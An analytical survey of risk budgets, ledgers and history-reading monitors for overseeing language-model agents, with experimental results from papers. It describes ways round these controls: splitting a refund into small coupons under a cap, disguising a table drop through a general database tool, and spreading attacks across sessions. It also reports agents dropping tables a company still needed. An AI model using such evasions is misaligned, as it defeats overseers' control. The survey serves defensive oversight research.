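*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proved that the regret of any learning program, which is how far it falls short of the best plan while it learns, must in the worst case grow exponentially with γ times the number of steps. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, counted the practice runs needed to find a nearly best plan. In the hardest cases the number grows as

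exp(γ × G)

where G is the largest total reward that a run can yield, which for an overseer corresponds to the largest total loss. They also give an algorithm that needs no more than this, apart from smaller factors. The best earlier guarantee was roughly the square of this exponential. In their hard case for a cautious learner, failure is so rare that the learner seldom sees it, yet just common enough to affect the score.

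The exponent depends on the worst total loss, not directly on the number of steps. If a disaster ends the run, the worst total is L, and the exponential is about 20 at γL = 3 and 22,000 at γL = 10. If losses can add up over 1,000 steps, the worst total is 1,000L, and the exponential has 1,303 digits at γL = 3. This bound applies when the learner has no information about how the steps are related. If the steps are known to be independent and identically distributed, an overseer can estimate the chance of loss from single steps and calculate the 6.3L directly.

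The number of samples needed still grows exponentially, even with a simulator that can restart the agent from any state. For discounted problems with rewards of at most 1 per step, the October paper by Bahrami and colleagues proves an upper bound on this number that grows as exp(γ / (1 − d)), where d is the discount factor. The known lower bound grows at the same rate. With d = 0.99, the exponential is about 22,000 at γ = 0.1 and 485 million at γ = 0.2.

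An overseer that learns from the logs of past runs is closer to the setting of *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026), where the learner has a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. The same kind of exponential growth is unavoidable there in the worst case. The learner also needs more records when the data seldom cover the situations the best plan would enter, which may happen if the logs come from routine jobs and the new task is unusual.

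## Charging each action to a shared risk budget

Static, recursive and entropic scores all require probabilities for the rest of the run, which an overseer of a language-model agent seldom has. With a ledger, the overseer has to estimate only the risk of the next action. The overseer starts the run with a budget of risk, deducts a charge before each action, and refuses any action whose charge exceeds what is left.

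The overseer with a limit of 50 accepted the 100 actions in twenty batches of five, although each action had a 1% chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000. If the overseer instead starts a ledger at 50 and charges each action its expected loss of 10, it refuses the sixth action however the agent groups them, because earlier charges stay on the ledger. A ledger is also easy to audit, because anyone with the list of charges can redo the subtraction.

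### Risk allocation in robotics

Engineers who plan routes for robots were using this kind of accounting long before there were AI agents to oversee. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, start from the observation that the operator of an underwater vehicle wants to limit the chance of losing it during the whole mission, not at each moment. Such a limit on the probability of failure is a chance constraint. They divide it among the steps with Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound, which holds that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances:

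if the chance of failure at step t is at most δₜ, and δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T ≤ δ, then the chance of failure during the mission is at most δ

Risk allocation is the choice of the δₜ. Ono and Williams illustrate it with a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of a crash. A good driver takes that risk at the corner, where passing close to the wall saves time, and stays well clear of the wall on the straights. Their algorithm starts by giving each step an equal share of the risk and planning the best route. It then moves risk from steps that aren't using their full share to steps where the safety margin constrains the route, and plans again.

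They tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay close to the seabed of Monterey Bay for 20 steps, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. The planned route hit the seabed in 3.7% of 100,000 simulations and averaged 55 metres above it. An older method, which used a cruder bound and spread the risk evenly, averaged 99 metres and almost never hit the seabed, leaving most of the allowed risk unused.

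The approach later developed into a planner for small passenger aircraft that lets a passenger request at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, point out that planners that only penalize failure heavily can't guarantee such a limit. Engineers still use the same inequality, for example in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

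Boole's inequality holds however the steps are related, so the overseer doesn't have to assume that they are independent. But ignoring those relationships can overstate the total risk and waste part of the budget. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) notes that a planner using the inequality neglects correlations. For the 5,000 actions that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the inequality gives the worst case, 50%, even if the true chance is far lower because a single hidden flaw would make many of the actions fail together.

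A robot's planner has the whole route before it divides the risk, so it can save some of the budget for the more dangerous parts, but an agent's overseer usually sees one proposed action at a time. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) develops a more flexible budget, in which the planner carries a risk threshold from step to step. With each action, the planner also picks a new threshold for every state that could follow, strict in some and generous in others. The cost of the step plus the recursive risk of the new thresholds must not exceed the current threshold. This requires the probability of every next state throughout the run, a requirement that a ledger is meant to avoid.

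### The price of an action and the reserve for it

Hao-Hsuan Chen, a researcher in risk management and insurance, applied the ledger to AI agents in two papers of May 2026. The theory is in Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, which prices an action by comparing it with a safe default:

price = ρ(loss if the agent takes the action) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default)

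Here ρ is a time-consistent risk measure, preferably the entropic one, and both terms use the same assumption about what the agent does afterwards. The safe default is the least committing action that keeps the same intent, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or logging a proposed deletion instead of deleting. A contract fixes the default before the run, so the operator can't pick whichever default makes an action's charge look small. Negative charges count as zero, so an agent can't earn credit by doing something safe.

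In the data-table example, an unchecked write has a 1% chance of losing 10, which scores 1.81 with γ = 0.5. If the safe default causes no loss, the charge to the budget is 1.81. If leaving the table damaged is certain to lose the company 1, the charge falls to 0.81, because holding back also does harm.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, turns the theory into a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It handles each proposed action in three phases:

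1. Quote. The program classifies the action, looks up its safe default and calculates a reserve, which is the estimated price plus a margin for error.
2. Bind. If the reserve fits in the remaining budget, the program deducts it and issues a permit for that one action. Otherwise it carries out the safe default or refers the action to a person.
3. Commit. The tool accepts the permit only if the action, the contract and the relevant data are the same as when the program gave the quote.

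The agent never holds the passwords to the tools, so it can propose an action but can't carry it out without a permit. If the action turns out to be harmless, the program still keeps the reserve.

The guarantee uses Boole's inequality again. The incremental loss of an action is the harm it does beyond its safe default. Suppose that, given everything that has happened so far, the reserve at step s covers the incremental loss except with probability εₛ, and that these error allowances add up to at most ε over the run. Then the chance that any reserve falls short is at most ε, so

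P(total incremental loss ≤ total reserves ≤ starting budget) ≥ 1 − ε

Chen divides the allowance evenly. With ε = 5% and 100 steps, each reserve may fall short with a probability of 0.05%.

In other words, the VaR of the run's total incremental loss, at a tail share of ε, is no more than the budget. The ledger avoids the failure of recursive VaR, which ignored another 5% of outcomes at every step, because its 5% covers the whole run. But like VaR in general, it doesn't limit how bad the outcomes in that 5% can be. With an allowance of 0.05%, the guarantee requires no reserve for an action with a 0.04% chance of ruining the company. Only the entropic price, which the program includes in every reserve, would make the reserve for such an action large.

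The two papers also give different guarantees. The theory paper guarantees that, with high probability, the total of the prices stays within the budget. The losses can still exceed the budget, because a write priced at 1.81 can lose 10. A reserve of 1.81 would cover the price in full but the loss only 99% of the time. To cover the loss with an allowance of 0.05%, the reserve has to be 10, so its size depends mostly on the allowance.

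Chen cautions that the theory's guarantee concerns only the accounts and does not imply that charging an agent improves the outcome. If the agent has no safer way to do its task, the charges may only make it give up.

A ledger also needs some model of the future to set its charges, though not to subtract them from the budget. The charge for an action depends on the loss of the whole run after it, which Chen proposes to estimate from a simulator, a causal model or past logs. An overseer without any of these can charge only for direct harm. In the cloud-storage job, opening the production database does no direct harm but raises the expected loss from 13.6 to 132, so a ledger of direct harms would let the agent do it without any charge.

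### What the budgets allowed in tests

Chen measured how much an agent may do at each size of budget. There were four environments: agents changing a real Postgres database, a simulated refund desk, and published records of an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, serving retail and airline customers. The budget needed to release half of the agent's authority, roughly the share of its consequential actions that the program lets through, differed by a factor of 22:

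| Environment | Runs or scenarios | Budget needed to release half |
|---|---|---|
| Refund desk | 5 | 289 |
| Retail customers | 30 | 576 |
| Airline customers | 30 | 1,014 |
| Database | 360 | 6,457 |

One passage of the paper says the database runs never reached half, but the paper also gives their maximum as 55%, which matches the table. Chen interprets the order as a measure of how irreversible the worst actions are in each setting. That is plausible, since a refund is capped and a dropped database table may be lost permanently. But the spread also reflects the losses the tests assume, and the paper presents it as a finding about these four environments only.

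For the database test, three language models each made 30 attempts at four clean-up tasks with no restrictions. The program then replayed the 360 recorded runs under different budgets:

| Budget | Average loss per run | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | $153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53% |

With a budget of 5,250, the runs lost nothing because the program allowed no action that required a reserve. Dropping a table requires a reserve of about 6,400, so a budget of 6,500 allows exactly one such action, and the average loss rises to nearly 90% of the average without restrictions. The guarantee still holds, because a loss of about $1,000 is well within a budget of 6,500. An operator who sets a budget accepts losses up to that amount, and in this test those included all the losses the company wanted to prevent.

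The test provides little evidence about how risk builds up over a long run. Every action with a risk charge needs a budget of more than 5,500, so two need more than 11,000. The largest budget was 8,000, so the program never allowed more than one such action per run. The retail and airline records contain 91 of these actions in 60 runs, or about 1.5 per run. The ledger's main advantage is that it adds up many small risks, and these experiments hardly tested this.

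The refund desk tells us more about the cost of refusing, because the simulator also counts a loss for turning down legitimate requests. With no restrictions, the average loss was $302, and a fixed cap on each action reduced it only to $287. A budget of 400 released 63% of the agent's authority with a loss of $52, while a budget of 700 released 77% with a loss of $147. The tightest budgets released only 20% but had the lowest loss, $13, so the simulator seems to assign a fairly low cost to refusals.

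Replayed agents can't react when the program refuses an action, so Chen also ran the three models live on two database tasks, five times each. With a budget of 500, none of the 30 runs caused a loss, again because no consequential action fitted within it. After the first refusal, the models proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 more priced actions on average. In all five attempts with a budget of 6,500, both OpenAI models dropped a table that the company still needed. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five.

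### Small payments and disguised commands

Chen sorts actions into seven classes, three of which the contract exempts from the risk budget: reading, adding records without overwriting any, and payments up to a cap. Reading draws on a separate privacy budget. The exemptions keep the agent useful when the risk budget is small, but they also leave gaps. For example, inserting a row that creates an administrator account would presumably be exempt, because it overwrites nothing.

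The stress tests found two such gaps. A refund of $500 needs a reserve of 675, so the program blocks it when the budget is 500. But ten coupons of $50 each fall within the cap, so the agent could give away the same $500 for free. The repair adds up all payments within a boundary, here one merchant and one customer over a rolling time window, and sets

reserve = 1.5 × max(total paid − 50, 0)

Ten coupons then need 675 in total, the same as the single refund. Chen proves that charges of this form add up to the same total however the agent divides a payment inside the boundary.

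That alone doesn't block all the coupons. The first uses none of the budget and each later one uses 75, so a budget of 500 would still allow seven of them, worth $350. Chen adds a rule that the program must calculate the charge for a whole bundle before it allows any part of it. With this rule, the program blocks all ten. But the program has to recognize that the ten coupons belong together, which is easy in a test that submits them as a bundle and much harder when an agent proposes them one at a time.

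The other gap let the agent drop a table by sending the command through a general-purpose database tool. The program classed the command as an ordinary outside request, reserved 230 for it instead of 1,000, and let it run. The repaired version checks the command itself before setting the reserve. The original version already caught other disguises, including a deletion renamed as archiving and a change in the order of the actions. Both repairs cover only the patterns in the tests, and neither helps if an attacker gets the tools' passwords.

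### Tail scores checked against what is left

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, also use a shared budget, but they deduct something else. Before each action their overseer does the following:

1. It has the agent's language model generate 200 possible outputs for the proposed action.
2. It gives each output a cost, using fixed rules about the tool and its inputs together with a rating from another language model.
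3. It averages the worst 5% of the costs, with somewhat more weight on the worst of them. This is a spectral risk measure.
4. It compares the result with the budget of 20 minus the costs of the steps already taken. If the score is higher than that, it rejects the action and has the agent try another. After about three failed attempts it ends the run with a safe reply.

They tested this on Agent Security Bench, a public collection of attacks on agents, with four language models, the newest being GPT-5.2. In a direct attack the hostile instruction is in the user's prompt, and in an indirect one it is in material that a tool returns. The success rates below are averages over the four models, and the later rows each change one part of the method:

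| Version | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Full method | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| Plain average instead of the tail | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| No extra weight on the worst outcomes | 62.5% | 38.7% |
| One sample instead of 200 | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| No shared budget | 85.5% | 55.0% |

Attacks that plant a hidden trigger in the agent succeeded 85% of the time without the defence and 35% with it. When nobody attacked, the agents completed 61.8% of their tasks without the defence and 63.6% with it. The defence takes about 2.3 times as much computation.

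The overall reduction is large, though close to half of the direct attacks still succeed. The results for the separate parts are harder to interpret. With the plain average, the defence has almost no effect, which fits the argument that averages hide rare disasters. But without the budget, the agents do worse than with no defence, so something else must differ between those versions. The weights follow the exponential function between 0.95 and 1, so the largest is only 5% bigger than the smallest, and the score is practically CVaR. Such a small difference can hardly explain a rise in successful attacks from 45% to 62.5%.

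Pan and colleagues report a false positive rate of 36.7% on another benchmark, AgentDojo, but this figure probably doesn't measure how often the overseer blocks harmless work. For every method, the rate equals the share of ordinary tasks that the agent failed to complete, and even the undefended agent, which blocks nothing, has a rate of 43.3%.

### Charging for danger or for damage

Both designs have a budget and account for rare losses, but they can produce opposite results. Suppose the budget is 20, and each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of causing a loss of 60 and otherwise causes no loss.

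Under the rule of Pan and colleagues, with equal weights on the worst 5%, a step's tail score is 0.01 × 60 / 0.05 = 12. (Their own weights give 12.2.) The step passes because its score is below the remaining budget of 20. If it does no damage, the budget stays at 20 and the next step passes too. After 100 steps, there is a 63% chance that at least one step has done damage of 60, three times the budget. The overseer stops the run only after that damage has occurred.

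With Chen's reserves, spreading a 5% allowance evenly over 100 steps leaves 0.05% for each step. A cost of 60 has a 1% probability, which far exceeds the allowance for one step, so the reserve must be at least 60 and the overseer refuses the first step.

There are useful rules between these two:

| Rule, with a budget of 20 | Steps allowed | Chance of a cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the tail score with the budget left after realised costs | All, until a loss | 63% |
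| Deduct the tail score from the budget before each step | 1 | 1% |
| Deduct a reserve, with the 5% allowance spread evenly | 0 | 0% |
| Deduct a reserve, with the 5% allowance spent on five steps | 5 | 4.9% |

The last row shows risk allocation as roboticists practise it. If each of the first five steps gets an allowance of 1%, none of them needs a reserve, and the overseer stops the run after the fifth. Chen lets the operator choose such a schedule. But an overseer that reviews one proposal at a time can't determine whether the first five steps are the ones worth the risk.

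Deducting each action's tail score from the budget would be a small change to the method of Pan and colleagues. It would guarantee that the CVaR of a fixed list of actions is at most the budget, because CVaR is subadditive. The guarantee weakens when the agent's next action depends on what it finds. In the data-table plan, for example, the ledger would deduct 2 in either state, although the whole plan has a CVaR of 2.8.

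The method of Pan and colleagues is less lax in practice than the illustration suggests, because it charges each step by how risky it looks, and it charges something even for a harmless step. Its fixed rules assign 0.4 to a simple read, before the language model's rating adjusts it, and about 47 to an irreversible action of the most dangerous kind aimed at an outside target. The budget therefore shrinks even during a safe run. Fifty simple reads would use up the whole budget of 20, so the same budget could not serve an agent that takes thousands of steps.

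Systems that limit an agent's spending face the same choice, and its effect is easy to measure there. *Token Budgets* (2026) examined a gateway that receives the price of each language model call only after the call returns. On average, the gateway overshot its limit by the cost of the call that crossed it. An overshoot of one call hardly matters when calls cost a fraction of a cent, but when an agent can delete a database, a single action may do all the damage.

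*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that agents run on, reserves the maximum computing resources an operation could use, then replaces the reserve with what the operation did use. If nobody can tell what happened, it charges the maximum. Applying this method to harm would relax Chen's rule considerably. With a budget of 60 and no refunds, the overseer allows one of the 100 steps. With refunds, it allows steps until one of them does damage. The total loss still never exceeds 60, as guaranteed, but the chance of losing the 60 rises from 1% to 63%. Refunds therefore suit an operator who can accept losing the whole budget and only needs to avoid losing more. They also require harm to show before the overseer returns the reserve, and the harm from a leaked password may not show by then.

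### Refused work and wrong prices

Holding reserves makes the overseer refuse useful work early, which Chen openly accepts in exchange for the guarantee. In the database test, allowing every priced action would have required an average reserve of 9,602 per run, about nine times the average loss without restrictions.

The longer the run, the smaller each step's share of the risk budget. Splitting a 5% allowance evenly over 5,000 steps gives each step 1 in 100,000, and a reserve that strict is close to the worst loss imaginable. An always-on agent has no last step, so its shares have to keep shrinking. One workable schedule gives step s the share ε / (s × (s + 1)), where ε is the total allowance. These shares add up to ε over an endless run, but with a 5% allowance the thousandth step gets only 1 in 20 million. Smaller shares also need more past examples to calibrate them. The operator can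 start a new budget every month, but each new budget allows the same risk again.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents that share one budget and all respond to the same jump in prices. Each agent is limited to $50,000 per order, and their company can tolerate a total loss of $250,000. With only the separate limits, losses exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 simulations, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With a breaker that halted the agents once observed losses reached the tolerance, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance if they were observed instantly and 2.2 times if they were observed late. With a ledger that charged each order to the shared budget in advance, losses never exceeded the tolerance.

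The ledger approved all routine orders before the price jump but only 14% of those during it. Once the budget ran out, ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. Actual losses were only about 48% of the tolerance. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but a third of the simulations then exceeded the tolerance.

Mohammadi charges each order its 95th-percentile loss, without dividing the remaining 5% probability among the orders. This works for purchases, where losses vary moderately and tend to even out. It would fail in the illustration above, where a 1% chance of a loss of 60 would be charged at zero.

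A shared cause can make even reasonable charges wrong for every agent at once. When the price jump also cut the share of each order's value that the company could recover from 75% to 25%, actual losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of simulations, although the ledger showed no problem. Boole's inequality doesn't prevent this, because it allows for any dependence between steps only if each reserve is large enough given what has already happened. A detector that raised the charges helped only if it reacted almost immediately, and a delay of a fifth of the burst made it no better than no detector.

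Charges that are too high are also much easier to notice than charges that are too low. When Mohammadi set the charges four times too high, the agents completed only 5% of the purchases they proposed, by value, which any manager would notice within a day. With charges at half their proper level, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of simulations, and a manager could not have detected this from the ledger.

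## Monitors that read the whole history

A ledger adds up scores for separate actions, so it can miss harm that arises only when actions combine. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share the summary with a team. It searches the customer records, reads the emails, saves the findings to a working file and sends the summary, which still contains raw customer data, through an outside email service. Each step is routine, so an overseer that judged the steps separately would probably score all four near zero, and the total would be near zero too.

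Someone could write a rule against this combination, but with 100 kinds of action there are a million possible sequences of three. A learned monitor can recognise a dangerous combination from its training or from past runs, even if nobody listed it in advance. It also works without an estimate of the harm each action might do.

### From a history to a decision

Written rules can still cover the combinations that people know about. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define a policy as a function of the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the action breaks a rule. One of their policies scores any outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has read, as a fraction of the top of the scale. Another returns 1 if a high-risk agent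 proposes an external action and the path contains no human approval. If the policies return π₁ to πₖ, then

step score = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₖ)

This formula allows any dependence between steps, because each policy takes the path itself as input. But it treats the policies as independent of each other. If two policies each return 0.5 because of the same doubt about the same email, the step scores 0.75, although the chance of a violation may be only 0.5. For most policies, the overseer can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, instead of rereading the path.

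Kaptein and colleagues present a framework but no experiments. Their risk budget limits the expected total, over all tasks, of the score at each task's last step, so it can miss risky actions earlier in a task. Under their rule for outgoing messages, for example, an agent that emails sensitive data and then saves a log ends the task with a score of 0. Using each task's highest score instead would at least count the email.

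Dhodapkar and Pishori replace the path with a short description: the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its action can be undone. Twelve rules turn the 60 possible descriptions into five risk levels. From 285 runs they estimated how often an agent moves from one level to another in a single step:

| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated |
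|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

This is an absorbing Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one and at least one state is permanent. If P is the table written as a matrix, then

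P(violation within h steps, starting at level i) = the entry of Pʰ in row i and the "violated" column

From the mild level, the chance of a violation within five steps is 46%. Let Q be the part of P that covers the first four levels, and R the column of their one-step chances of violation. For a run without end, the chance of eventual violation is (I − Q)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, and it equals 1 from every level. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent will violate safety if it runs unsupervised for long enough, though they advise caution in interpreting this. The result follows from their model's design, which has no state for a finished task and in which every level leads to a violation with some positive probability.

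The chain assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. Real runs partly break this assumption. A model that uses only the current state predicts the next one correctly 75% of the time. Accuracy rises to 82% when the model also uses the previous state, and to 84% with the previous two. But adding the previous state made no difference in catching violations.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, let a neural network learn its own description of the run. The network is recurrent, meaning that it keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at every step, so a check costs no more late in a run than early on. It produces two scores for each proposed action. The hazard score hₜ estimates whether the action itself would do harm, and the accumulated score rₜ estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. The monitor smooths rₜ in two ways, with a plain average mₜ over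 recent steps and with a moving average eₜ in which older scores fade:

eₜ = β eₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) rₜ

combined score = 1 − (1 − a hₜ)(1 − b eₜ)(1 − c mₜ)

Here β is between 0 and 1, and a, b and c are weights, with each weighted term kept between 0 and 1. The monitor blocks the action if hₜ is too high and pauses the run if the combined score is too high.

The network can learn any dependence between steps that its training runs contain. But the last formula treats eₜ and mₜ as separate evidence even though both are averages of the same scores, so the result isn't a probability. The averages also give old scores little weight (0.05% for a score from 50 steps ago when β = 0.9), so only the network's own summary can retain an early warning sign.

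Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply the same kind of formula, known as a noisy-or, to the steps themselves. If the steps have risk scores s₁ to sₙ between 0 and 1, then

run score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

This is the exact probability of at least one failure if the steps fail independently with those probabilities, or if each score is the chance of failure at that step given that no earlier step has failed. Opoku and Banahene prove that the run score is at least the highest step score and at most the sum of the step scores. A noisy-or therefore can't detect a dangerous combination by itself. If each of the four steps in the customer feedback task scores 0.01, the run scores at most 0.04, unless the step scores already take the history into account. A long run can also score high when every step is harmless, since 5,000 steps that each score 0.001 give a run score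 of 0.993.

Their guarantee doesn't depend on the run score being a correct probability. They take n past runs with known outcomes and choose the highest acceptance threshold for which

(1 + the number of past runs that the overseer would have accepted and that failed) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The chance that the overseer accepts a new run and the run fails is then at most the target. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, but the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that a new run is statistically like the past ones. Under the formula, a stricter target requires more past runs. A target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999, even if no accepted run failed.

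### Whether the history helps

Opoku and Banahene compared an overseer that scored the whole run with one that scored only the final answer. The target was to accept a failing run in no more than 8% of cases. In one test, an agent retrieved a passage, answered a question from it and checked whether the passage supported the answer. After they made retrieval harder, the final-answer overseer accepted a failing run in 12.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for the whole-run overseer. The whole-run overseer also intervened slightly less often, in 55.0% of runs instead of 58.8%. In their other tests it intervened more often, which by itself lowers the risk of accepting a failing run.

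The results for SafetyDrift look more dramatic. On 72 test runs, the Markov monitor caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step in isolation caught 52.6% and flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

But the monitor's input also included the type of task, and that alone can account for its result. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs, 80 of 100 data-handling runs, and only 6 of 157 technical runs. On a test set with the same mix, a rule that flagged every communication or data-handling task, whatever the agent did, would catch 36 of 38 violations and wrongly flag 4 of 34 safe runs. Those are exactly the monitor's rates. The labels are also a poor standard for the language model because they depend mostly on which tools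 and files the agent used. An email with all customer data removed could still count as a violation.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, provide a better test, with about 6,200 simulated transcripts. In some, a user divides a harmful task into smaller requests. In others, the agent follows a hostile instruction in material that a tool returned. For each harmful transcript they marked a window, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the goal. The table shows results for one open model, Gemma 4, when it may flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts:

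| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided tasks caught | First flag in the window | Hostile instructions caught | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only; the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole history; the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Whole history; the intent of all messages together | 96% | 17% | – | – |
| Quotes picked from the history | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

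Reading the history clearly helps with both kinds of harm, but what the monitor is asked to judge matters at least as much. The monitor that judged overall intent could not distinguish harmful from harmless transcripts when both contained hostile instructions, and even its strictest setting flagged 63% of the harmless ones. The agent refuses the instruction in the harmless transcripts, so a monitor has to look at what the agent did. Even monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged, on most models, 28% to 48% of runs in which the agent refused the harmful request at the first opportunity.

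The same Gemma model wrote all the transcripts and simulated the tools, so these figures may not carry over to real agents. The window figures for divided tasks are also somewhat too high, because choosing the threshold on separate data lowers them by about 12 percentage points on average.

Seeing more history doesn't always make a monitor better. Rauno Arike and colleagues, from whom Pramod and colleagues took the idea of picking out quotes, found that monitors often do better when they see less. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a recurrent network with one that had no sequential memory at predicting when agents would fail ordinary tasks. On a standard measure of accuracy, the recurrent network scored 2.4 and 0.5 points higher on two benchmarks and 2.4 and 1.8 points lower on two others. But memory was essential in DreamGuard. When Lin and colleagues removed the recurrent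 part, the monitor caught every harmful run in one benchmark, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 73.7%.

### When monitors step in

An overseer has to stop a harmful run before the damage is done, but ideally not before there is a reason to. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on 1,139 simulated runs that each lead towards a hazard. The window for stopping a run opens at the first visible sign of risk and closes just before the turn at which harm becomes irreversible. GPT-4o did best, but it stopped the agent within the window and named the right kind of risk in only 40.7% of runs. On average, the models stopped 46.6% of runs too early and 0.4% too late. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

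The low figure for late stops is weak evidence of skill, because every run contains a hazard and an overseer that stopped all agents at the first turn would never be late. Many models seem to have reacted to alarming words such as "transfer" or "knife". Sun and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones and left the events unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro and QwQ-32B had both stopped more than 60% of runs too early. After the change, 115 of Gemini's early stops moved into the window, but only 27 of QwQ's did.

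Pramod and colleagues found the same tendency in their monitors, which often flagged preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. An overseer may reasonably accept early stops in a short task that could end in a deleted database. But an agent that takes thousands of steps will come across many alarming words, and a monitor that reacts to them would rarely let it finish.

DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96% of the unsafe SafetyDrift runs. Lin and colleagues had trained it on other runs from that collection, and judging by the percentages, the test set seems to have had only about 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. On a benchmark of data leaks and unauthorised access, DreamGuard intervened that early in only 35% of unsafe runs.

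### Harm spread over several sessions

A monitor can only combine the steps within its boundary. If one harmful task runs across several accounts, each transcript may look harmless even to a monitor that reads all of it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works across accounts:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
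2. The system groups the request with similar ones from other sessions.
3. If a request is suspicious enough, or its group has gathered enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

The last stage is expensive but rare, so about 99% of traffic sees almost no extra delay. Brown and colleagues mixed harmful cybersecurity campaigns into simulated traffic:

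| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One transcript at a time | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across sessions | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | One transcript at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across sessions | 65.8% | 1.5% |

The advantage is moderate. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it, even a late one. At a refusal rate of 1.5%, the monitor would also wrongly refuse about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations, in a set that contains 272 harmful ones.

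In a later exercise, six people spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after about 8,000 tokens (word pieces), so history beyond that point seems to have added little.

### False alarms on long runs

False alarms add up over a run just as small chances of disaster do. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step flags 99.3% of harmless 5,000-step runs if its errors are independent.

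A monitor that rereads the same history at every step is unlikely to make independent errors. If something odd but harmless happens early in a run, the monitor may flag it at every later step, so the false alarms cluster in fewer runs. Developers therefore have to measure the false alarm rate on whole runs of realistic length. The SafetyDrift runs have 2 to 25 steps, so they are weak evidence about runs of 5,000 steps.

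Accurate probabilities don't solve the problem either. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple example. Suppose a monitor correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. An overseer who stops every run with a chance below 1% might expect to stop few good runs, but would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the low-scoring group is so much larger.

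### Tests that hold at every step

Sequential tests can limit the false-alarm rate over a whole run, however long it lasts. The overseer keeps a number M as its evidence against the run. M starts at 1 and never goes below zero, and in a harmless run its expected next value is never above its current one. Ville's inequality then says that

P(M ever reaches 1/α in a harmless run) ≤ α

where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. The same applies to a gambler who takes $1 into a fair casino. Suppose he goes home as soon as he has $20. His expected holdings can't exceed $1, and a chance p of having $20 contributes 20p to them, so p is at most 1 in 20, however long he plays. Statisticians call M an e-process, a term that also covers any non-negative process that never exceeds such an M.

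Sadhuka and colleagues use the ratio

Mₜ = (probability density of the scores so far in failing runs) / (probability density of the scores so far in successful runs)

In a successful run, the expected next value of this ratio equals its current value, even if the scores depend on each other. In a failing run, its logarithm grows faster on average than the logarithm of any other e-process.

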